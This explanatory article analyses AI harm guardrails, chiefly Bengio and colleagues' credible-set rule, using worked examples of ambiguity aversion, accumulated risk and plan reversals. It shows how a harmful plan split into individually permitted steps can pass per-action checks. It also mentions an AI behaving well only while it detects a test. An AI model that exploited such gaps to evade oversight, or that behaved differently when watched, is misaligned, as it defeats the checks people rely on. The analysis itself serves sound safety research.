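# Splitting a harmful plan into permitted steps, and the dynamic inconsistency of ambiguity-averse harm guardrails

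## What an ambiguity-averse harm guardrail is

A harm guardrail is a check that runs while an AI system is operating. It estimates the probability that each action the system proposes will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, has developed the idea with several groups of co-authors since 2024. His case for it starts from the limits of testing. Developers can't try every request and every answer before release, and a clean test result may mean little. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that an AI system could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

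A guardrail is ambiguity-averse if it treats uncertainty about the probability of harm as itself a reason for caution. When credible accounts of the world disagree about how dangerous an action is, the guardrail uses the most alarming one. This policy is easy to defend for a single action, but it has two problems over a sequence of actions. Small permitted risks can add up to a harmful plan, and a guardrail that always uses the most alarming account may reverse its earlier verdict when new evidence comes in.

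### Theories and a committee of experts

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked the proposal out mathematically. Their basic object is a theory, meaning a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. The system starts with a list of theories τ₁, τ₂, and so on, finite or countably infinite, and gives each a prior probability P(i), its plausibility before any evidence. One theory on the list, with index i*, is the true one, and nobody knows which. As observations Z₁, …, Zₜ come in, Bayes' rule turns the priors into posterior probabilities:

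$$P(i \mid Z_{1:t}) = \frac{P(i)\,L_i}{\sum_j P(j)\,L_j}$$

Here $Z_{1:t}$ is all the observations so far, and $L_i$ is their probability under theory τᵢ. The more probable the observations are under a theory, the more weight it gains.

Harm is represented by a binary variable H, equal to 1 if the harmful outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. Given the history so far and a proposed action, each theory assigns a probability to H = 1. Developers do not have to write down a formula for harm, but they do need a process that generates data about it, which the paper leaves to future work. The theories can also represent uncertainty about what a safety instruction means, since two of them may agree on every physical fact and differ on which outcomes count as harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use this point in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where the guardrail is part of a larger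 plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In that plan, the guardrail raises a warning if the probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals.

To motivate their rule, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but no one knows which member. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, that member can be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of the danger, the result is at least as high as the correct member's estimate. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the committee also needs a rule for which theories to admit. Otherwise, a single far-fetched theory could block an action.

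### The rule, and how α and C set it

The guardrail blocks action a at time t if

$$\max_{i \,\in\, I^{\alpha}} \; P(H = 1 \mid Z_{1:t},\, \tau_i,\, a) \;>\; C$$

Here C is the per-action threshold, the highest harm probability at which the guardrail still permits a single action. The credible set $I^{\alpha}$ contains the theories that remain plausible enough, given the evidence, for the guardrail to use.

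The parameter α, a number between 0 and 1, determines which theories the guardrail uses. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their posterior probabilities. It includes a theory if that theory's posterior is at least α times the running total up to and including it. At α = 1 only the top theory qualifies, and the set grows as α shrinks.

A toy case makes this easier to see. An AI agent that looks after a hospital's computer network proposes to restart a server, and four theories about that server are in play. (A real theory would cover the whole world; these differ in one fact.)

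| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability of a restart | Posterior ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server is idle | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| It runs the payroll | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| It feeds the ward monitors, which have a backup | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| It feeds the ward monitors, which have no backup | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Let C be 0.10. With α = 0.3, the credible set contains the first two theories, the maximum is 0.02, and the guardrail allows the restart. With α = 0.1, the set also includes the third theory, the maximum rises to 0.20, and the guardrail blocks the restart. With α = 0.04, the set contains all four theories and the maximum is 0.60.

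The obvious alternative to the worst-case rule is an averaging rule, which weights each theory's harm probability by that theory's posterior and compares the sum with C. In the hospital case the sum is 0.071, so the averaging rule allows the restart. It counts the fourth theory in proportion to its plausibility, one part in twenty, whereas the worst-case rule either excludes that theory or lets it decide the outcome. The worst-case rule considers only the worst of the theories it includes, so with a large α it can be more permissive than the averaging rule. At α = 0.3 its figure is only 0.02, because it excludes the two alarming theories that the average still counts. A very small α makes the rule stricter, and in the paper's bandit experiment it blocked nearly everything.

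Bengio's group has since moved away from using the maximum. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses a single posterior estimate of harm. It withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by a set amount or more, compared with staying silent. The paper calls this amount α, which is unrelated to the size of a credible set. A dangerous reading of the situation still pushes this guardrail towards withholding, but only through its weight in the average. Objections to worst-case reasoning therefore apply much more to the 2024 design than to its successor, while the worry that permitted risks add up applies to both.

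### What the guarantee assumes

The 2024 rule is appealing because a theorem limits the chance that it ever underestimates the probability of harm. If α is smaller than δ × P(i*), where δ is the tolerated failure probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum over the credible set is at least as high as the true harm probability, simultaneously for every action and time step.

The proof tracks the posterior probability of the true theory. Misleading evidence can lower this probability, but Bengio and colleagues show that its reciprocal never rises in expectation. They compare the reciprocal to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a stock has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting price, because otherwise buying it and waiting to sell at that price would be profitable on average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the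 true theory's posterior never falls below δ × P(i*), where P(i*) is its prior probability. When this holds, a guardrail that considers every theory with a posterior at or above that level always includes the true one, so the highest harm estimate among those theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

The theorem does not require independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions change what it observes next. For independent observations, the paper gives a simpler rule that takes the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability and uses its harm probability as the bound. That bound is valid only after some unknown amount of data.

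The theorem does need the true theory to have a positive prior probability. If P(i*) is zero, no α is small enough. The paper illustrates the problem, for independent observations, with a fair coin and a system whose prior allows only two possibilities, a coin biased towards heads and a coin biased equally towards tails. The log of the posterior odds between these two wrong theories follows a random walk, and each theory comes close to certainty infinitely often. Theories drawn from such a prior may all agree and still be wrong, so their highest estimate of the probability of harm does not bound the true one. Bengio states the requirement as a "sufficiently broad prior", which is demanding for a prior over complete descriptions of the world.

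A longer list of theories also has a drawback, because it spreads the prior more thinly and so requires a lower α. If the prior gives the true theory a probability of 1 in 100 and the designer wants a failure probability of 5%, α must be below 0.0005, and a theory with a posterior of 1 in 2,000 can still block an action. The designer cannot calculate the right α, since P(i*) depends on which theory is true, so in practice choosing α means judging how much prior probability the true theory received.

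The credible set looks clearly better than an average for one kind of doubt. Suppose H = 1 means that harm occurred in one theory, and that someone recorded harm in a second. While the records are accurate, no observation can separate the two theories, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the prior favoured the second theory, an averaging rule could go on discounting the first indefinitely. With a small enough α, the credible set very probably keeps both until the records first fail. If an agent proposes to tamper with the records, the guardrail then still assesses the proposal under the first theory, which counts against the proposal if that theory treats tampering as harmful.

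### Ellsberg's urn and the worst-case rule

Decision theorists studied this way of choosing long before anyone applied it to AI. Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. Would you rather win a prize if it is red, or if it is black? And would you rather win if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

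People commonly choose red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets doesn't change that, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Both popular bets have a known chance of winning, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow". Economists call this kind of uncertainty risk. The bet on black has a chance somewhere between 0 and 60 in 90, and uncertainty about which probability is right is called ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones.

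Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, uses a version of the puzzle with 100 marbles, 30 of them red and 70 blue or yellow. Anyone who splits the 70 evenly gives blue a probability of 0.35 and red 0.30, yet most people still bet on red, so the aversion is starker than in Ellsberg's urn. He shows that the worst-case rule, which economists call maxmin, reproduces these choices. It evaluates each option by the theory in the set that is least favourable to that option, and picks the option with the highest worst-case value. In Ellsberg's urn, the worst-case values are 1/3 for red and 0 for black in the first choice, and 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow" in the second, so the rule selects both of the popular bets.

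The guardrail applies the same worst-case rule to the probability of harm. Let the value of an action under a theory be the probability that no harm follows, 1 − P(H = 1). The lowest such value over the credible set is 1 minus the highest harm probability, so a guardrail that blocks whenever the highest harm probability exceeds C requires a worst-case value of at least 1 − C. Suppose C is 4%. The guardrail allows an action if every credible theory gives it a 3% probability of harm. It blocks an action if the theories' probabilities range evenly from 0 to 6%, although their average is also 3%. This is the same pattern as the preference for red over black in Ellsberg's example. Full *maxmin* ranks options, whereas the guardrail only sorts them into allowed and blocked, and the agent chooses among the allowed ones.

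The guardrail takes the maximum so that its bound holds whichever credible theory is true, whereas a person who picks red when betting on an urn may simply dislike not knowing the odds. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives related reasons for going by the least favourable hypothesis: an agent's list of hypotheses may be wrong, or its environment may respond to its policy, and in either case the average may be the wrong thing to optimise.

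Under the worst-case rule, the least favourable theory depends on the option under review, which causes most of the difficulty later on. The rule values a bet on black as if the urn had no black balls and a bet on yellow as if it had no yellow balls, but an urn with 60 balls in those two colours cannot lack both. A guardrail can likewise block an action because of one theory and block its alternative because of another theory that contradicts the first.

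### Judging again after new evidence

Theory-by-theory updating means applying Bayes' rule separately to each theory in the set when evidence arrives, and keeping the whole updated set. A theory drops out only if the evidence had zero probability under it.

Halpern thinks this procedure's most serious weakness is perhaps that it fails to capture learning. If a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and 66 of the first 99 tosses come up heads, the evidence favours 2/3 by 2³³ to 1, or more than eight billion to one, but the set of probabilities for the next toss is still {1/3, 2/3}. His remedy is a cut-off q, which discards any theory that gave the evidence too low a probability relative to the best theory in the set. The guardrail's α similarly excludes theories, but it uses their posterior probabilities. With equal priors on the two theories, any α of practical size would have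 excluded the 1/3 theory long before the 99th toss. The guardrail recomputes its credible set from scratch at each step, so an excluded theory can return.

A decision rule is dynamically consistent if a plan it ranks best at the start still ranks best at each later step the plan reaches. Averaging over theories with Bayesian updating is dynamically consistent. The worst-case rule with theory-by-theory updating may not be, because the least favourable theory can change as evidence comes in.

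One dispute about the guardrail is what unit it should judge. The 2024 rule compares a single action with C, but a guardrail could assess the whole trajectory of actions and observations, or deduct each permitted risk from a fixed budget. Bengio and colleagues now set one threshold for each release and another for the whole deployment, and say that the system's builders must still establish how the two relate. Another dispute is whether worst-case judgement can be consistent over time, or whether a guardrail that uses it will approve the first steps of a plan and then stop the agent from finishing.

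## The case for judging one action at a time

Many guardrails that researchers have built for AI agents judge one action at a time. One example is in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. This guardrail uses the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the agent's proposed action to classify the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. A false alarm may therefore lead to one extra attempt instead of ending the task.

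### What a single check can do

The most obvious advantage is speed, since an agent has to wait for the verdict before every action. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *DreamGuard* that their guardrail takes an average of 25 milliseconds per check, while guardrails that pass the whole growing record of a task to a language model often need several seconds. Over a task of 200 actions, their guardrail would add 5 seconds of waiting, compared with nearly 17 minutes for one that takes 5 seconds per check. It keeps track of the past in a fixed-size summary, which it updates at each step instead of rereading the record.

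These speeds are for trained classifiers. For each action, the 2024 credible-set rule has to find the credible theory under which that action looks most dangerous, while the agent waits. Bengio and colleagues list doing this efficiently as an open problem.

A check before the action can also prevent harm that no later review could undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. In the 2024 paper, the harm probability can be any function of the theory, the situation and the past data, so a check on one action can account for consequences that arrive months later. Under the Scientist AI plan, the guardrail would weigh long-term harm even when it supervises a narrow system such as a self-driving car.

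The case is strongest for plans in which every step is necessary for the harm. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. The exposure happens at the last step, so a guardrail with access to the history can prevent it there. Suppose one public link in a thousand exposes something confidential. A guardrail that considers only the request for a link puts the probability of harm at 0.001 and allows the request. If it also has a record of where the file came from, it puts the probability near 1. Blocking the first two steps is unnecessary and would hinder everyone who moves files for ordinary reasons.

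Bengio's group intends its guardrail to have this information. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes a guardrail that analyses the "actions, responses and history" of other AI systems.

Some evidence suggests that checks of this kind work in time. In tests by Lin and colleagues, their guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe long trajectories. That measure applies only when there is a hazardous action, meaning a step that would trigger a concrete harm if the agent carried it out. Some dangerous plans contain no such step, because their danger comes from many small chances of harm added together.

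Checking single actions is provably enough for a guardrail with no tolerance for risk. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, call such a run-time check a shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classical shield, which blocks any action with a nonzero chance of leading to a bad state. A system that starts in a safe state and only moves to other safe states never reaches a bad one, so checking each action keeps the whole sequence safe. But many useful actions have a tiny chance of ending badly, and the classical shield may block most of them.

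A practical guardrail therefore needs a threshold above zero, and it matters a great deal which probability it compares with that threshold. It could use the chance that the action causes harm immediately, the chance of harm at any time in the rest of the plan, or how much the action raises the chance of harm.

### A limit on the immediate harm of each step

The simplest rule is to judge an action only by the harm that might follow directly from it. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planning algorithm for agents under a risk limit, calls this the action's immediate risk and distinguishes it from the risk of executing a whole sequence of actions. The 2024 paper uses immediate risk in its illustration, which calculates the probability of harm by multiplying the chance of each possible next state by the chance that the state is harmful, then adding the results.

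Let the per-action threshold C be 0.01, and let an agent take 100 actions. Each has a 0.009 probability of causing harm, given that none has happened so far. Every action passes. The probability of at least one harm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.009)^{100} \approx 0.60$$

Bengio and colleagues make the same calculation in a footnote. If each action has a 0.1 probability of causing harm, the probability that at least one of 25 actions causes harm is about 0.93.

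The footnote explains a result from the experiment. In each episode, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a set limit. One guardrail "cheated" by using the true theory, so its harm estimates contained no error. Over 10,000 episodes, it kept deaths near zero when C was small enough, but its death rate was high at C = 0.1. These deaths therefore came from risks that it had estimated correctly and permitted. Among the guardrails with a credible set and a high α, early deaths at C = 0.1 became so frequent that they also reduced the agent's reward.

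The figure of 0.60 assumes that each step carries an independent risk. Suppose instead that all 100 actions depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a backup works, and that the first action would cause harm if it doesn't. The total risk is then only 0.009. If the guardrail can observe that the first action did no harm, it lowers its estimate for the others to zero, and its estimates still add up to the right total. If the harm would appear only much later, the estimate stays at 0.009 for every action, and the sum is a hundred times too high. A high sum of permitted risks can therefore reflect either a real danger or one risk counted many times.

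If each of T actions has a harm probability of at most C, the probability that at least one causes harm is at most T × C, whether or not the risks are connected. This follows from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), a control engineering paper, relies on this inequality. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to blocks of steps in automated driving and concludes that the total violation probability grows at most linearly with time. If the risks are independent and the total is small, the limit is close to the true probability. Ten such actions at 0.009 each have a total harm probability of 0.086,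 against a limit of 0.09. For 100 actions at a threshold of 0.01, the limit is 1, which provides no guarantee because every probability is at most 1.

### Why δ is paid once and C at every step

The 2024 theorem has two sources of danger, and they behave differently as a task gets longer. One is δ, the chance that the credible set ever loses the true theory. It is a single charge for the whole deployment, because the theorem covers all time steps at once. The other is C, which the guardrail tolerates afresh with each action, even when its bound holds. Together they give

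$$P(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta + T \times C$$

To see why, we can divide the possible histories into two groups. In the first, the true theory drops out of the credible set at some point. These histories have a combined probability of at most δ. In the second, the true theory is always in the set, so each permitted action has a true harm probability of at most C, and Boole's inequality limits these histories' contribution to the total probability of harm to T × C. This division works because the history before each action determines whether the true theory is in the set when that action is taken.

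The theorem holds for all steps together, so δ is added to the limit only once. If it held only for each step separately, δ would have to be added at every step as well. With δ at 0.05 and 100 steps, that part of the limit alone would be 5, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The theorem also covers every action the agent might propose at each step, so an agent cannot get round it by searching for a proposal whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

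C has no such protection. A designer who wants a total of at most 0.10 over 100 steps, with δ at 0.05, must set C at 0.0005, or at 0.000005 for 10,000 steps. More evidence can make the guardrail's estimates more accurate, but it does not relax this requirement, because an action whose true harm probability is 0.009 still passes a threshold of 0.01.

### A limit on harm in the rest of the plan

Accumulation is very different if H stands for harm at any time from now until the end of the task, even though the guardrail's inequality stays the same. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "joint chance constraint" for a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and notes that most earlier work approximates it because the exact problem is very hard to solve.

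The law of total probability explains why this rule does not let risk build up. Let a be the first action and z what the agent observes after it. Then

$$P(H \mid a) = \sum_z P(z \mid a)\,P(H \mid a, z)$$

The first estimate is the probability-weighted average of the estimates that could follow it. It already includes the risks of later steps, so a plan that passes the first check has a total harm probability of at most C, however many steps it contains.

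Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database. It first copies them, which is harmless, and then switches over. With probability 0.9 the copy is clean and the switch has a 0.002 chance of causing harm. With probability 0.1 the copy is faulty and the chance is 0.05. At the start, the total chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068, so the plan passes at C = 0.01. The plan with 100 steps at 0.009 fails at its first step, because the estimated chance of harm over the whole plan is 0.60. It would pass only if each step's risk were about 0.0001 or less.

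If the copy turns out to be faulty, the next check gives 0.05, and the guardrail blocks a switch that belonged to an approved plan. If stopping there is harmless, blocking it lowers the total from 0.0068 to 0.0018. The bound of C holds without the later checks, but they are a safeguard in case the first forecast was wrong.

With a credible set, the total is at most δ + C, compared with δ + T × C for the immediate-harm limit. This improvement depends entirely on correctly forecasting the continuation, including the agent's own behaviour. The total is at most C if an agent submits one plan and keeps to it, but each new plan gets a fresh allowance, so m changes of plan raise the limit to (m + 1) × C. For an agent that replans at each of 100 steps, the limit is again 100 × C.

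A guardrail without information about the agent's later actions must rely on an assumption about them. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) optimistically allows an action if some series of later actions would keep the chance of a violation below a limit. It does not track the risk the agent has already taken, and the paper acknowledges that the agent may still reach a state where the guarantee fails. In the example of 100 actions at 0.009, the agent could stop after each one, so the best continuation adds no risk. The estimate is therefore 0.009 every time, and the total again reaches 0.60.

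The opposite assumption is that the agent will do the worst thing available to it. In the 2024 paper, a theory covers the agent's behaviour as well as its surroundings, so the worst-case rule can come closer to this assumption. One credible theory on which the agent later misuses its access may be enough to block a harmless first step. Heck and colleagues built shields on both assumptions, each of which tracks how far the agent has departed from the assumed behaviour. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical one, and the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

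They also prove that no shield of this kind can both guarantee the limit and leave every compliant agent alone. In their example, the limit on total harm is 0.5, and an agent lands with equal probability in one of two situations, each offering a safe action and one that leads to certain disaster. An agent that would choose disaster only in the first situation has a total risk of 0.5 and complies, while one that would choose it in both has a total risk of 1. Both agents behave identically in the first situation, since they differ only in what they would have done in the second. A shield must therefore either allow the choice there and fail to stop the second agent, or block it and interfere with the first. Applying the rest-of-plan limit thus requires a forecast of the agent's choices in situations that may never arise, and watching the agent cannot fully check that forecast.

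### A limit on the rise in the log-odds of harm

Both of the limits so far use the total probability of harm, which may include harm that has nothing to do with the action. Suppose H is a serious power cut in a region this year, with a probability of 0.05 whatever the AI system does. At C = 0.01, the rest-of-plan limit blocks every action, including a weather report. Bengio and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 design, which compares releasing a prediction with withholding it:

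$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold})$$

Here logit p is the log-odds of p, and α, the per-query threshold, is the smallest Δ at which the guardrail withholds the prediction. In the power cut example, a weather report changes nothing, so Δ is zero and the guardrail releases the report. The comparison assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. If silence or inaction carries its own risks, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and an agent needs a conservative action to fall back on.

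Log-odds treat small probabilities strictly. At α = 0.6, the guardrail blocks a release that would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, a rise of about 0.69 in log-odds, although an absolute threshold of 0.01 would allow it. But nothing in the rule refers to the level that the probability has already reached. Start from a background of 0.001, and let each release raise the log-odds by 0.5 above the level that the previous ones produced:

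| Releases | Probability of harm | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | none |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

Every release passes, and after fourteen of them harm is more likely than not. Each rise of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65. This barely changes the probability at the start, but by the end one release adds 12 percentage points.

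Heck and colleagues found the same weakness in an older type of shield, which blocks an action if it raises the probability of reaching a bad state by more than a set factor. For small probabilities, this is almost the same as a limit on log-odds. The factor applies to the lowest risk still achievable from the current state, so a risky step raises the baseline for judging the next one. In their example, with a limit of 0.1 on total harm, the shield permits each of two actions, but an agent that takes both exceeds the limit. One of those actions is acceptable only if the agent made the safer choice earlier, which a shield with no memory cannot check.

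### Two releases that each suffice for the harm

Comparing a release with withholding it can also fail when two or more releases would each be enough to cause the harm. If two people each set a fire that would burn down the same house, either can point out that the house would have burned down anyway.

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.9 if the system releases prediction A, prediction B, or both, and 0.001 if it releases neither. The threshold α is again 0.6. In the 2026 definition, the two forecasts for A differ in what happens to A, but the rule for deciding all other queries stays the same. The result depends on whether the guardrail's information about B includes what happened to A.

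Suppose first that it does not, so the decision on B cannot respond to the decision on A. If the guardrail is going to release B, the probability of harm is 0.9 with or without A. Δ is zero, and A passes. The check on B has the same form, with A now certain to be released, so Δ is again zero and B passes too.

Withholding both is also consistent with the rule. If the guardrail will withhold B, releasing A would raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.9. That is a rise of 9.1 in log-odds, far above α, so the guardrail withholds A. By the same reasoning, it withholds B. The rule by itself therefore does not determine whether the harm happens. Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding software choose the safer option when several predictions are each consistent with their own effects. A similar provision would select the safe outcome here, but their definition of the guardrail does not include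 one.

A history prevents the dangerous outcome if A comes first and the history records whether the guardrail released it. If the guardrail released A, B would add nothing to the log-odds of harm and would pass. If it withheld A, B would raise the log-odds by 9.1 and would fail. The check on A can therefore compare releasing A, which gives a harm probability of 0.9, with withholding both, which gives 0.001. The guardrail then withholds A, and later B. This works only if the forecast for A correctly predicts how the guardrail will treat B. In the 2026 paper, a history of past queries is an optional part of the context, but whether the rule works in this case depends on it.

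The rest-of-plan limit would stop A with or without the history, because 0.9 exceeds any reasonable C. The limit does not depend on whether the harm would have happened anyway, so it avoids the problem of redundant causes but also blocks the weather report.

### α for one release and A_safe for the whole deployment

Bengio and colleagues use a separate threshold, A_safe, rather than α, to limit total harm over the whole deployment. It limits how much the guarded system may raise the log-odds of harm compared with a system that withholds every prediction, and the designers must choose it by judging how much risk is acceptable. The total rise is 7.0 in the example with fourteen releases, and 9.1 in the example with A and B if both are released. Either would exceed an A_safe of 1, although every release satisfied an α of 0.6.

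Their main theorem concerns the training of the predictor that supplies the harm estimates. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would exceed A_safe. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Predictors are grouped by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C_bad, which is unrelated to the threshold C, limits how many times larger training can make that share. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, but the paper argues from the structure of the problem that both should be small.

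The argument suits harms that require many wrong judgements. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. To allow this harm, the predictor must wrongly rate the chatbot's reply as safe 10,000 times. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. In the paper, this calculation only illustrates the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

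Harm can accumulate even if every estimate is exactly right, as could be the case in the table above. The theorem therefore does not show that a limit of α on each release keeps the total below A_safe, even for a perfect predictor. Bengio and colleagues state this as a separate condition, which designers must check or assume for the particular harm and deployment. If the condition failed, the ideal predictor would count as dangerous, and the predictors closest to it very probably would too. R_shell could then be near 1, and the theorem would offer little reassurance. LawZero also notes that the safety case does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

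For a deployment of limited length, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, either as a fixed allowance for each or as a running risk budget. The size of each share depends on how the rises combine. If they added up, fourteen releases under an A_safe of 1 could each have about 0.07. In the case of A and B without a history, the two measured rises sum to zero but the total rise is 9.1, so no division of the allowance would prevent the harm.

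## The objection that ambiguity aversion reverses its own plans

Small permitted risks can add up under any rule with a threshold above zero. The worst-case rule has the further problem that it can rank one plan above another at the start, then switch to the lower-ranked plan halfway through because of new information. Economists have known about such reversals since at least the 1980s, and two economists, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, used the reversals to argue against ambiguity aversion in general.

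Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (published in a journal as *The ambiguity aversion literature*, 2009), criticise a school of economics that treats the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn as rational and dislike of ambiguity as a matter of taste. They borrow their test of rationality from two founders of that school, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. By this test, a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing an analysis that contains no new facts. People who judge an event to be less likely than one of its special cases fail the test, because they are embarrassed once someone explains the mistake.

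Ellsberg's choices look reasonable for a single bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that problems arise when a person makes several decisions and learns something between them. Anyone who accepts the choices as rational must then also accept reversing plans, letting decisions depend on money already spent, and being willing to pay to avoid free information.

### A plan reversed halfway

Suppose the pressure gauge on a storage tank shows a dangerous rise, and an AI agent has to respond. One of three mechanisms is real. Their labels match the colours of Ellsberg's urn, and so do their probabilities:

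- R: a chemical reaction is producing gas. This has a probability of 1/3.
- B: a pipe is blocked.
- Y: the gauge is faulty and the tank is fine. B and Y have a combined probability of 2/3, in unknown proportion.

The agent first tests the gauge. If the gauge is faulty, no harm follows. If the gauge works, the agent must either vent or cool the tank to keep it from bursting. Venting causes harm only under R, and cooling only under B.

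Let b be the probability of B, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Each value of b is one theory. At the start, a plan to vent has a harm probability of 1/3 under every theory. A plan to cool has a harm probability of b, which is 2/3 at worst. The worst-case rule therefore selects the plan to vent.

The test then shows that the gauge works, which rules out Y. Theory-by-theory updating gives

$$P(R \mid \text{not } Y) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + b}, \qquad P(B \mid \text{not } Y) = \frac{b}{1/3 + b}$$

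| | Harm from venting | Harm from cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test, range over theories | 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Before the test, worst case | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After "not Y", range over theories | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 |
| After "not Y", worst case | 1 | 2/3 |

Cooling now has the lower worst case, so an agent that follows the rule switches to it. The agent started with a plan whose probability of harm was 1/3 under every theory, and it will carry out one whose worst-case probability of harm is 2/3.

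Under any single theory, the test does not change the ranking of the two actions. If b is 0, venting is certain to cause harm once the test has ruled out Y, but the chance of reaching that point was only 1/3. If b is 2/3, the agent is sure to reach that point, and venting then causes harm with probability 1/3. Either way, the probability of reaching that point and then causing harm by venting is 1/3. After the test, the rule ignores how likely the result was under each theory, so it evaluates venting at b = 0, where the probability of harm is now 1. It evaluates cooling at b = 2/3, which contradicts the value it uses for venting.

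The plan reverses because the test removes a hedge. Before the test, venting is safe under B or Y, whose combined probability is known, and any probability that B lacks goes to Y. Without Y, venting is safe only under B, whose own probability is unknown.

The switch is a mistake only by the standard the rule used at the start. If b is 0.1, cooling causes harm in 10% of cases and venting in 33%, so the switch helps. If b is 2/3, the switch doubles the rate of harm.

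A guardrail with a threshold has a different problem. Let the threshold C be 0.4, which is far too high for real use but keeps the arithmetic simple. If the guardrail judges the rest of the plan, it approves testing the gauge and then venting, because that plan scores 1/3. After the test shows "not Y", venting scores 1 and cooling scores 2/3, so the guardrail blocks both and the tank bursts.

Ambiguity aversion only partly explains this. Someone who was sure that b was 1/3 would also raise the harm probability of each action to 1/2 after learning "not Y", and a threshold of 0.4 would then block both actions. A fixed threshold can stop an approved plan after any news that is bad enough, as with the faulty database copy. But the change in ranking comes from ambiguity aversion alone.

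The 2024 guardrail's credible set excludes theories that fit the evidence poorly, but the guardrail can still reverse its ranking when α is small enough for its safety theorem. Suppose there are only two theories, b = 0 and b = 2/3, each with a prior probability of 1/2. "Not Y" is three times as likely under the second, so observing it changes their probabilities to 1/4 and 3/4. If α is above 1/4, the guardrail drops the theory with b = 0, the worst case for venting stays at 1/3, and the original ranking survives. But the safety theorem requires α to be below δ × 1/2, where δ is the tolerated failure probability. For any δ under one half, α must then be below 1/4, so the guardrail keeps the theory with b = 0, which causes the reversal.

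The same reversal can affect a panel of experts. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, consider a government that judges climate policies by its most pessimistic adviser, as some versions of the precautionary principle recommend. The advisers agree that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low with probability 1/3, but don't know how the remaining 2/3 divides between medium and high. The first policy pays off if sensitivity is low or high, and the second if it is medium or high. The worst-case chance of paying off is initially 1/3 for the first policy and 2/3 for the second, so the government prefers the second. If the advisers learn that sensitivity is not high, those chances become 1/3 and 0, and the government switches to the first. Bengio's committee of wise people, which adopts its members' highest estimate of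 danger, could reverse its plans in the same way.

### Why it would pay not to run the test

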